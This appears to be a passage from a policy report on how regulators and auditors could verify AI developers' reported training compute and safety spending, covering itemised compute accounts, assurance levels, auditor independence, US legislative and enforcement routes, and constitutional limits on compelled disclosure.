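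To catch underreporting, an auditor has to find out what the chips were doing the rest of the time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this compute accounting and defines it as measuring how much computing someone used and verifying that declared uses explain a high share of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer could use it to prove it didn't do something, such as train a model above a given threshold. In the example, the developer would have to account for more than 86% of its computing to show that the remainder was too small for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

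An honest compute report may still not match the chip records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of recomputation. The European Commission excludes recomputation from a model's total, so an auditor comparing that total with chip records would need to see it on a separate line. Otherwise, the extra computation would look like a hidden project.

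A developer could also divide its work between several cloud companies, so that none of them sees the whole. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that cloud companies should share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. They propose that each cloud company calculate its customers' FLOP twice a year and check the hours against its bills. If it can't measure utilisation, it could assume a standard rate or infer one from power use. They want to enforce American limits on who may use advanced chips, but the same reports would help check a developer's figures. They rate the method as moderately effective and relatively invasive.

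Companies can falsify records, and even physical inspections aren't foolproof. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly used non-working replicas of servers, with serial-number stickers, to fool inspectors, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The best reason to collect several kinds of evidence, such as bills, power readings and job records, is that a consistent set would be harder to fake than any one of them.

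### What an itemised account would add

An itemised compute account would let an auditor test each use of computing separately, since Casper and colleagues would have developers show how they calculated its cost and compute. For the $1 billion bill, an invented account might look like this:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 140 | Job records, and the formula based on parameters and tokens |
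| Post-training | 40 | Job records and saved versions of the model |
| Experiments and discarded runs | 150 | A sample of jobs, plus all the largest ones |
| Generating training data | 30 | The amount of data generated, including rejected samples |
| Safety work | 20 | A sample of jobs, compared with the definition of safety work |
| Serving customers | 90 | Sales and usage records |
| Idle time and failures | 20 | Fault reports |
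| Unexplained | 10 | None |
| **Total** | **500** | **Cloud invoices** |

The unexplained line is only 2% of the total, but at 40% utilisation it comes to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is enough to hide the training of a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but not one above California's threshold of 10²⁶. How large a gap an auditor can accept therefore depends on which law the account is for.

The line for experiments would be an easier place to hide a large run, because it covers more compute than the final run. A developer could train a second large model and record it there as research. A random sample of jobs could easily miss that job, so the auditor should examine every job above a certain size.

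Chip records don't cover answers bought from another company's model, but Casper and colleagues note that an auditor can check what the developer paid for them.

### Evidence about safety spending

Safety spending leaves records too. Accountants can attach project codes to costs and add up everything charged to, say, alignment research. Staff time records show how people divided their hours, and compute tags show the purpose of each job run on the chips.

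Developers would need to keep these labels consistent across thousands of jobs. Chan and colleagues suggest using one automatic classifier to tag jobs sent to a computing cluster and another to tag records of what AI agents did inside the company. They also suggest time-tracking software that uses AI to categorise what is on a researcher's screen. They accept that this raises privacy concerns and would miss time spent thinking about a problem away from the office. But an auditor could easily test automatic tags by running the same classifier again on a sample.

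With good records, an auditor can test whether a company followed its own rule for classifying safety work. Suppose the rule counts a job only if its main purpose is to reduce risk, and the company reports 20 million chip-hours of safety work. The auditor could pick 200 of those jobs at random, read their plans and interview the researchers. If 30 turned out to be ordinary product work, and the jobs were of similar size, about 3 million chip-hours would probably be misclassified.

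An auditor can't establish that the rule is sensible. The hypothetical developer in the safety spending discussion could report a share of 4% under a narrow definition or 20% under a broad one, and an auditor could correctly confirm either figure. Someone else has to choose the definition, as FASB did when it decided which costs charities must show separately.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should be free to set their own measures instead of just validating the ones a company picked. That makes sense when an auditor is testing whether a model is dangerous, because a company could pick tests it knows the model will pass. It would work badly for spending figures, because two companies with different auditors would again use different definitions. Brundage and colleagues want audits to follow criteria set in advance, but say nobody has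 yet written a detailed set that the field accepts.

### How sure would an auditor be?

Accountants usually offer one of two levels of assurance. For **limited assurance**, they ask questions, look for inconsistencies and report whether anything suggests the figure is materially wrong. For **reasonable assurance**, they test the underlying records and give an opinion that the figure is right in all material respects. British charities have a similar choice between an independent examination and a full audit.

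An accountant giving limited assurance on the $1 billion example might compare the reported FLOP with the bill and ask about any gap. For reasonable assurance, the accountant would trace jobs from the scheduler to the invoices and recalculate the total. Neither level of assurance guarantees that the figures are correct. An error is material if it could change a reader's decision, so a 5% error might not matter for a model far above a legal threshold but could matter a great deal for one just below it.

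Brundage and colleagues propose a more detailed scale, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for audits of a developer's safety and security. The costs are their own loose estimates:

| Level | Length | Evidence about compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Mostly the company's own statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Allocation records and samples of training logs | $1 million or more |
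| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full compute accounting, with cryptographic protection for the logs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Checks on the chips themselves, and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year |

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to an audit, since even several million dollars is less than 1% of a $1 billion computing bill. The cost estimates also cover much more than compute and safety spending, so auditing only these figures might well cost less.

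An AAL-2 audit would probably be enough to test a claim such as "this model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP", but not "we trained no other model above 10²⁶ FLOP". An auditor at that level still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, and can't rule out undisclosed training runs. Ruling them out requires the compute accounting at AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues described in January 2026 as at least very difficult. They thought it might be ready by early 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

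A developer might also refuse to hand over some records. Brundage and colleagues say that if the developer has no good reason for refusing, the auditor should assume the missing records would be unfavorable to the developer, as financial auditors do. For a compute total, that could mean counting unexplained chip-hours as training.

### Compute distribution and capital share

In work from the research organisation GovAI, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is taking over AI research. Two of them would also help check a developer's accounts.

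The first is the distribution of compute usage. A developer would report how many FLOP it used for pre-training, mid-training (a stage between pre-training and post-training), post-training, evaluation, experiments, its own use of AI models, and serving customers. Chan and colleagues expect this to be fairly feasible because developers already track compute closely to control costs. They warn that companies might categorize activities differently, so a common template would also need to define each category.

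The second is the capital share, which is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing:

Capital share = computing costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

A company that spends $6 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and other research costs has a capital share of 75%. A rising share could mean that AI is replacing researchers, that chips have become more expensive, or that the company is wasting chips.

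The two metrics are more useful together, because an auditor can check one against the other. At $2 per chip-hour, $6 billion buys 3 billion chip-hours, or about 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the speed and utilisation in the earlier example. If the company reported only 10²⁷ FLOP of research computing, it would have to explain the difference. Low utilisation in experiments might account for some of it.

Neither metric has a line for safety. Evaluation comes closest, but it includes tests of ordinary performance and leaves out alignment research. Adding a safety line would be easy, though it would bring back all the arguments over what to count.

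Chan and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify these numbers, since the companies would collect them. A company might, for example, understate how much of its research AI does because it fears government intervention. They suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect some of the data using standard methods. This would make the figures harder to manipulate, but the organisations would still depend on the companies for access.

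### Who should see the figures?

Anyone can use published figures, including competitors. Chan and colleagues rate compute distribution as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's total resources and how productively it uses them. They rate the capital share as moderately sensitive because it reveals how spending is structured but no particular techniques.

**Regulator-only reporting** keeps the breakdown confidential while still letting officials compare companies. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for both metrics. The EU's AI Office can already request training compute figures confidentially. But the public has to trust officials to notice problems and act on them. Casper and colleagues also warn that sharing sensitive information with regulators creates security risks.

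**Auditor-only access** keeps the figures from officials as well, and outsiders get only the auditor's conclusion. An auditor could confirm that a model was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP without disclosing how much less. That may be enough to apply a threshold, but it wouldn't help lawmakers choose the next one. Brundage and colleagues prefer to combine the tiers, with a shortened report for the public and a full one for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already checked omissions of this kind. It reviewed an unredacted Anthropic safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

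Chan and colleagues also raise the option of **industry totals**. A government could collect each company's figures in confidence and publish only the sum. This would show whether safety work across the industry was growing, but not which company had neglected it. Totals also hide each company's figures less well when so few companies report. If five developers together report 100 million chip-hours of safety work, one that contributed 40 million knows that the other four average 15 million. With only two companies, each could work out the other's figure exactly.

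Competition law affects who should collect the figures. Belfield argues that publishing sensitive commercial information, or giving it to a government, shouldn't raise competition concerns, but that sharing it privately with selected rivals might. Developers that want to compare their safety budgets would therefore be wiser to send them to a government or another third party than to each other.

The definition of a safety share is more useful to readers than a detailed breakdown, and much less sensitive. A company could publish the percentage, the total it is measured against and the rule for counting safety work, and show the individual jobs only to its auditor.

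### Who pays the auditor?

Most of these arrangements depend on an auditor that is free to report findings its client dislikes. Brundage and colleagues think that outside evaluators of AI models don't yet have that freedom. Developers take part voluntarily and negotiate the terms in confidential contracts. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing finding may lose access to the next model.

The proposed rules for auditors draw heavily on financial auditing. Lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the company they audit, and people who move between a developer and an auditor should observe a cooling-off period. Audit firms should keep their audits separate from consulting work and disclose any financial ties, and their payment must not depend on the audit's result.

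Some of these rules will be hard to follow in such a small field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, and many experts hold shares in the companies. As a compromise, they would let people who disclose their shares work on an audit but not lead it. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees is a common warning sign. A firm that audited only five developers, for equal fees, would get 20% of its fees from each. Large accounting firms would have less trouble with this limit because they have thousands of other clients. They already know how to test invoices and payrolls, but they would need to bring in specialists to read training logs.

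A company being audited usually chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues blame this arrangement for auditors rubber-stamping company accounts before the 2008 financial crisis. They want funding for AAL-3 audits to come from elsewhere, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. Insurers would want accurate answers about risks that could lead to losses they cover, but they would have less reason to care whether a safety budget was honestly labelled.

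Some of the people who wrote the paper have a conflict of interest. Several work for organisations that could carry out these audits, and two work for a company called AI Underwriting Company. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, and most of them are standard practice elsewhere. But the paper says there is little evidence on how well the alternative ways of paying auditors work, and it doesn't recommend one.

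## Who could enforce a standard without an AI regulator?

The European Union has an AI regulator. Its AI Office can ask developers for their training compute, and the European Commission can fine those that don't comply. The United States had no dedicated federal AI regulator at the start of December 2026. New York's new office for registering large developers comes closest, but the state's law doesn't require developers to report compute or safety spending to the office.

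A new federal AI agency looks unlikely soon. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 opposed creating a federal body to write AI rules, preferring existing regulators and industry-led standards (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But those majorities are too small to override a presidential veto.

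A standard would therefore have to rely on existing bodies, or on ones Congress might create for a narrower purpose. American charities' accounts developed in the same way. The table compares six routes, including two that depend partly on the main AI safety bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Route | Whom it reaches | Who writes the standard | Sanction | What it misses |
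|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities regulator and accounting board | Listed companies | The board for dollars, the regulator for other figures | Fines and investor lawsuits | Developers that stay private |
| State attorneys general | Developers that do business in the state | State legislatures | Lawsuits and civil penalties | A shared definition |
| Commerce Department | Developers that Congress or the president specifies | The department | None now; daily fines under the bill | Companies below the thresholds |
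| Licensed verifiers | The largest developers, under the bill | Each verifier, within the department's rules | Fines for developers, loss of licence for verifiers | A common method |
| Government contracts | Companies that sell to government | The agency that buys | Lost payments or contracts | Companies that can do without the sale |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Each company | None in law | Everyone else |

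### Securities regulation

The SEC decides what listed companies must disclose, and it accepts FASB's standards as the rules for their accounts. If FASB added a safety line to the breakdown of expenses that companies will soon publish, auditors would have to check it. A company that filed false figures could face SEC fines and lawsuits from its investors.

FASB mostly writes rules about money, but it and the SEC have dealt with physical quantities before. Oil companies that sell shares in the United States must report their proved reserves in barrels, using the SEC's definitions. FASB treats those figures as unaudited supplementary information because they are estimates. A compute account could work the same way, with FLOP or chip-hours in a supplementary table and dollars in the audited statements.

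This route would cover Anthropic and the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory. A developer that raises its money from a small number of private investors could avoid it. Securities law also focuses on what matters to investors, which depends on the size of the company. In the earlier illustration, nine months of Anthropic's safety computing cost about $680 million, enough to interest its shareholders. The same amount is less than 0.2% of Alphabet's annual revenue, so Alphabet's lawyers could reasonably leave it out unless a rule specifically required it.

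The SEC's priorities also change with its members. It adopted a rule on greenhouse-gas emissions in March 2024, paused it when opponents sued, and voted a year later to stop defending it. FASB is better protected from politics but slow; its work on non-profit accounts took seven years.

### State attorneys general

State attorneys general can act against private companies too. They enforce state laws against deceiving consumers, so they could sue a developer that reported a made-up safety share. They also supervise charities. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had some power over OpenAI because it began as a charity, and in 2025 they obtained safety commitments from the company before it restructured.

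But an attorney general needs a definition to enforce. Without one, a developer that counts all its refusal training as safety work hasn't lied. A settlement could bind one company to a counting rule, but not its competitors.

A state legislature could write a definition for everyone who does business in the state. States may act sooner than Congress, since Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships in November and won new attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio. The White House can still make it difficult for states to pass such laws. In Utah, a Republican's bill to require safety plans and incident reports from large developers cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate after the administration called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

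### The Commerce Department

The Commerce Department lost its power to collect compute reports when President Trump revoked the Biden order. It still includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards for American industry. NIST would need no new law to publish a method for counting training compute, but developers would be free to ignore the method.

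The FRONTIER Act would let the department compel developers to report on risk. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' risk plans, keep a list of large developers and receive reports of serious incidents. Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day.

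The bill doesn't require developers to report training compute or safety spending, but one clause might let the department ask for these figures. After each outside assessment, the largest developers would have to submit a report containing any additional information the Under Secretary requires by regulation. An official could try to use this clause to get an itemised account of compute, though a developer might argue that the account wasn't relevant enough to the assessment. A developer that published a false figure for the share of its spending that goes to safety might escape punishment, because the bill's ban on false statements in public reports covers only the subjects those reports must include, and spending isn't one of them.

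The department would have limited means to do this. As *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, the bill's only basis for the office is a single line in the definitions. The bill would charge large developers a fee, but only enough to run the register. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but couldn't lower it, even if smaller models became as dangerous as today's largest.

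State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports and could sue over violations. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argues that with several enforcers "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". If a future administration lost interest, states could still bring cases under the federal definition. But attorneys general couldn't issue the regulations that a compute report would need.

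### Licensed verifiers

Under the same bill, a very large developer would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would assess how the developer handles catastrophic risk and report at least every six months. It could demand unredacted records, which might include the invoices and job logs needed to check a compute total.

Each verifier would propose its own metrics and methods, and the department would decide whether they were adequate. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, sees this as the bill's main strength, because competing verifiers can improve their methods while a fixed rule goes out of date. Letting verifiers choose their own methods suits safety tests better than spending figures, which need a common definition. The department could supply one through its power to set minimum requirements for assessments,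 by requiring every verifier to check the same compute account.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, warns that the market for verifiers will take years to develop, while the bill would override state laws immediately. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the department licensing the first one able to take a client. If the department took its full 180 days to write the licensing rules, that deadline would fall at least 18 months after the bill became law.

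The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, whereas investors can sue a financial auditor that missed a fraud. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That rule would give verifiers a reason to look for danger, but not to check spending figures.

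California legislators proposed similar ideas in 2025. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some injury lawsuits. Australia similarly rewards charities that adopt its standard chart with simpler paperwork. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on conflicts of interest. Neither bill set a rule for counting compute or safety spending, so auditors would have had no common standard for checking the figures.

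Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would give evaluators even more freedom. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and that the department could never set standards for them. It cites a prediction by Charlie Bullock of LawAI that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Licensed verifiers would face the same pressure because developers would choose them too, but a licence at least sets a minimum standard.

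### Thresholds based on spending

Both bills need an accounting rule even though neither makes developers publish their spending, because each uses spending to decide whom it covers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind Anthropic's draft covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act looks at the previous three years and requires a company to pass both a revenue test and a spending test:

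| FRONTIER Act category | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework can classify the same company in opposite ways. Suppose two companies have each trained a model above the compute threshold. The first spends $500 million a year on development and earns $30 million a year. Over three years it has spent $1.5 billion and earned $90 million, so it is a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but falls outside Anthropic's framework. The second spends $1.5 billion a year on research and sells nothing. Anthropic's framework covers it, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't class it as a large developer.

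The FRONTIER Act at least defines which spending to count. It includes money spent on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, whether the company records it as an expense or an asset. This matters because the research expense in ordinary company accounts leaves out costs recorded as assets. If a developer spends $1.1 billion on research in a year and records $200 million of that as a software asset, its accounts show only $900 million of research expense. A $1 billion threshold based on that figure would miss the developer, while the bill's definition would include the full $1.1 billion.

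The definition doesn't specify how to divide shared costs. A developer that uses the same chips for training and for serving customers has to decide how much of the bill is "attributable" to development, and one just below the threshold has a reason to assign more of it to serving customers. Smaller developers could dispute the split for years, but it matters little for the biggest companies. Anthropic spent about $26 billion on computing and infrastructure between January 2025 and September 2026, so it would pass the $10 billion threshold even if only 40% of that went to development.

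The bill would require large developers to register their names, addresses and owners, but not their spending. As with California's compute threshold, officials wouldn't see which companies were just below the cutoff.

### Government contracts

Governments can also set conditions for the companies they buy from. Many companies that negotiate large federal contracts follow the Cost Accounting Standards, which govern how they divide shared costs between contracts. One of these standards covers the cost of a company's own research. Federal auditors check the records, and a contractor that knowingly submits a false claim can owe three times what the government lost.

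These standards exempt commercial products and services, so an agency that buys access to an AI model as it would buy office software gets no such accounts. The agency could require an itemised compute account in the contract, but the developer could refuse the sale. A company that earns most of its money from businesses and consumers might well refuse.

States might find purchasing rules useful if Congress limits their other powers. The FRONTIER Act leaves states free to set rules for their own purchases of AI, so California could require a compute account from any developer that wanted its business. But officials could apply such conditions selectively. Officials who dislike a company can find a reason to buy elsewhere. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch".

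### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

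An external auditor could be useful, but press accounts of the accord mention no common rule for counting compute or safety spending. Without one, each company could have its auditor confirm a figure based on its own definition. Amazon and Microsoft also train large models but aren't among the six signatories.

The accord could still have some legal effect. If a company tells its customers or investors that it follows the accord but doesn't, an attorney general or a shareholder may be able to sue over the false statement. Six companies under constant press attention may also comply better than the many British charities that ignored a voluntary standard in 1988.

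### Can the law make a company speak?

The First Amendment limits what a government can make companies disclose, because it protects them from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. The Supreme Court worked out much of the law on spending figures in three cases about charities.

In *Schaumburg* (1980), the Court struck down an Illinois village's ban on door-to-door fundraising by charities that spent less than 75% of their receipts on charitable purposes. One reason was that an honest charity that does research and advocacy may spend heavily on its own staff. In *Munson* (1984), the Court struck down a Maryland law that capped fundraising costs at 25% of the money raised but let the state grant exemptions. In *Riley* (1988), it struck down a North Carolina requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors, before asking for money, what share of their past collections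 had reached charities.

Under the same ruling, states can still require fundraisers to file detailed financial reports, can publish those reports themselves, and can prosecute fraud. A law that made AI developers file their safety share with an official, who then published it, would therefore be easier to defend than one that made every chatbot display the figure.

Companies that sell products have less protection than charities, because courts treat a charity's appeal for money as advocacy. Laws regulating commercial speech normally face intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial state interest and a law that directly advances it. Laws that compel other speech usually face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and few laws survive it. An easier test, from *Zauderer* (1985), applies to some purely factual disclosures about a company's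 own products or services. A reporting law's chances therefore depend heavily on whether judges see the figures as commercial speech.

In two recent cases, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered whether reports that the law requires from companies are commercial speech. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court held that these reports weren't commercial speech and that the requirement was probably unconstitutional, because it made companies take positions on controversial subjects. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the court treated the reports Oregon required from drug makers as commercial speech because they covered economic information about particular drugs on the market.

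Training compute is a fact about a particular model, so for a model on sale it looks more like the drug information. Compute for unreleased models is a harder case because there is no product on the market. Safety spending is harder still, because a company must decide what "safety" means before it can report how much it spends on it. A law could reduce this problem by requiring companies to report spending separately for categories such as cybersecurity tests and interpretability research, and letting readers decide which to add together.

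The SEC ran into a similar limit with its rule on minerals from war zones in central Africa. A federal appeals court in Washington let it require companies to investigate their supplies and report the results, but struck down a requirement to label products as having not "been found to be" free of conflict minerals.

xAI (2026) wants stronger protection. In a brief to the Supreme Court in March, it argued that compelled speech typically triggers strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit had radically expanded the category of commercial speech. If the Court agreed, even a law that asked only for a compute total might fail.

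### California's climate disclosure laws

California's climate laws are the nearest test of a technical accounting standard for private companies. SB 253 requires public and private companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to publish their greenhouse-gas emissions each year. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. The California Air Resources Board writes the detailed rules for both laws and enforces them, as Dechert's *Enforcement Of California Climate Disclosure Law Paused* (2025) explains.

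SB 253 relies on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which a business council and an environmental institute developed more than two decades before the law. Although that standard already existed when the state enacted the law in 2023, the first reports weren't due until 10 November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). A law on training compute would first have to create a standard or choose between competing proposals.

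Business groups sued in 2024. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Reply ISO Motion for Injunction Pending Appeal* (2025), they said that the state had tried to save the laws by calling the reports commercial speech without showing that they met the definition. The Ninth Circuit gave a divided answer on 9 November 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes in detail. No court has extended the ruling to AI, but its categories have rough equivalents:

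| Required disclosure | Ruling | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1: emissions from sources the company owns or controls | Allowed for now | Training on the developer's own chips |
| Scope 2: emissions from energy the company buys | Allowed for now | Training on rented chips |
| Scope 3: suppliers' and customers' emissions | Probably unconstitutional | Computing that a competitor used to answer purchased queries |
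| SB 261: the company's assessment of its climate risks | Probably unconstitutional | The developer's opinion on whether its safety spending is adequate |

The judges applied intermediate scrutiny to the Scope 1 and 2 disclosures. They accepted that the state had a substantial interest in giving investors accurate data and in reducing emissions, and that the disclosures directly advanced both. They rejected the state's third justification, preventing misleading claims, because it hadn't shown that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people. Lawmakers who wanted to expose inflated safety claims would need similar evidence that AI developers routinely mislead people. OpenAI's disputed 20% pledge is a single example and probably isn't enough to show a pattern.

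Scope 3 failed partly because the reporting company doesn't hold the data. It would have to collect figures from suppliers or use industry averages, and the judges thought neither would be accurate enough to justify the burden. The proposal by Casper and colleagues to estimate a competitor's computing from the price of its answers could meet the same objection. Counting the computing for a teacher model that the developer trained itself is easier to defend, because the developer has the records.

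SB 261 failed because it requires companies to predict future laws and lawsuits, and to judge how climate change should affect their business. A report of chip-hours already used involves much less opinion, even when some entries are estimates. Requiring developers to explain why their safety budget was sufficient would be closer to the kind of reporting the judges rejected.

The ruling is preliminary. The parties could ask for a rehearing or appeal to the Supreme Court, and they can still argue their full case in the trial court. That court must also decide whether SB 253 can operate without Scope 3. If it can't, Morrison Foerster expects the court to block the whole law. This seems unlikely, since National Law Review's *California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) notes that the statute expressly allows judges to remove one part and keep the rest. An AI law with the same kind of clause could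 still require a basic compute total even if judges struck down a broader category.

### Trade secrets

The Constitution also limits what officials can do with a company's secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's test data could be its property. The government could owe compensation for publishing data it had promised to keep secret, but not for data the company had submitted knowing officials might publish it. A compute standard should therefore state from the start which figures will become public.

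Confidential filing reduces this problem but can raise others. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped California from collecting the names of major donors from every charity, even though the state was supposed to keep them private. The ruling was based on donors' freedom of association, which a compute total doesn't affect. But the Court also noted that the state rarely used the information to start investigations, so officials who collect sensitive compute figures would be wise to show that they need them.

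The FRONTIER Act would let developers remove trade secrets from the public version of the safety reports it requires, if they described what they had removed and gave a reason. They would have to keep the removed material for at least five years. A similar rule for compute accounts could make the total public and keep the breakdown of experiments confidential, since competitors could learn more from the breakdown.

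### Can states act alone?

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas of transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reports. Transparency about risk includes information about a model's training if the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. States would therefore probably lose the power to demand compute figures for safety reasons, and the bill wouldn't require developers to give them to anyone else. General laws would survive, so a state could still make every large company report its electricity use.

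On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

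Letting states go further than federal law makes sense for safety rules, since an extra safety test required by California would add to the federal protection. It causes trouble for an accounting standard. If California counted discarded training runs and the federal rule left them out, the same model would have two official compute totals, and it isn't obvious which would be "more protective". Congress could avoid this by setting one national counting rule and letting states decide who must report and what penalties apply.

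The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override some of these laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding can discourage legislators. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the challenges to the original law.

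### Should reporting be compulsory?

Supporters of a mandate can point out that public scoring hasn't persuaded the largest developers to disclose their compute. A company that discloses when others don't also gives competitors information without getting any in return, so a rule that binds everyone reduces the disadvantage for companies willing to disclose. Some of the largest companies accept this reasoning for audits. OpenAI said in September that it supported the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement, the first time it had backed a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

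Mandatory reporting also commits governments to less than most safety rules do. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which governments can entrench bad policy by acting too early or leave the public exposed by acting too late. Mandatory reporting gives officials evidence for later decisions and leaves developers free to choose their own safety methods.

Opponents worry about conflicting rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, told a panel in December that states could define AI products differently, and that inconsistent rules cost smaller businesses most. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) also reports that Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind the failed bill, replied that states can test different approaches for Congress to build on. A reporting duty for developers above 10²⁶ FLOP would spare small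 businesses, but Schruers is right about definitions. State experiments help when nobody knows which safety rule works, but an accounting standard loses much of its value if each state has its own. The risk of conflicting definitions is a good argument for one national standard, but it doesn't show that there should be no standard.

CCIA's figures are less persuasive. The group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Most of the sum is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which has little to do with what it would cost a few developers to file accounts.

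A more serious objection is that a law could lock in a bad measure. New York's original bill counted only the final training run, and developers would have to follow that definition if the state hadn't dropped it. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring reporting in the statute and leaving the counting rule to a body that can revise it, as securities law does with the SEC and FASB. Anthropic's draft would prevent the Commerce Department from doing this for safety evaluators.

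Opponents also have reason to fear how officials might use the figures. An administration that wanted to punish a company could leak its compute plans or question its accounts repeatedly while ignoring a friendlier competitor. Requiring every developer to file the same fixed form on the same date, with an outside auditor's opinion, would give officials less room to single out a company than letting them ask individual companies for whatever they want.

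## Should the law set a minimum for safety spending?

In October 2026 Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator in California, announced the Frontier AI Safety Act. The bill would require major AI developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, report the investment publicly, and submit to independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*.

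No text of the bill seems to be public, and Becker probably still had to introduce it formally, because the legislature wasn't in session in October. The percentage, the definition of safety research and the enforcer are therefore unknown, and companies have had little to react to. The unit is also unclear, because "a percentage of their research" could mean money, staff or computing. The hypothetical developer described earlier put 8% of its researchers but only 4% of its research computing into alignment. If only alignment counted as safety research, the developer would meet a 6% minimum for staff but not for computing.

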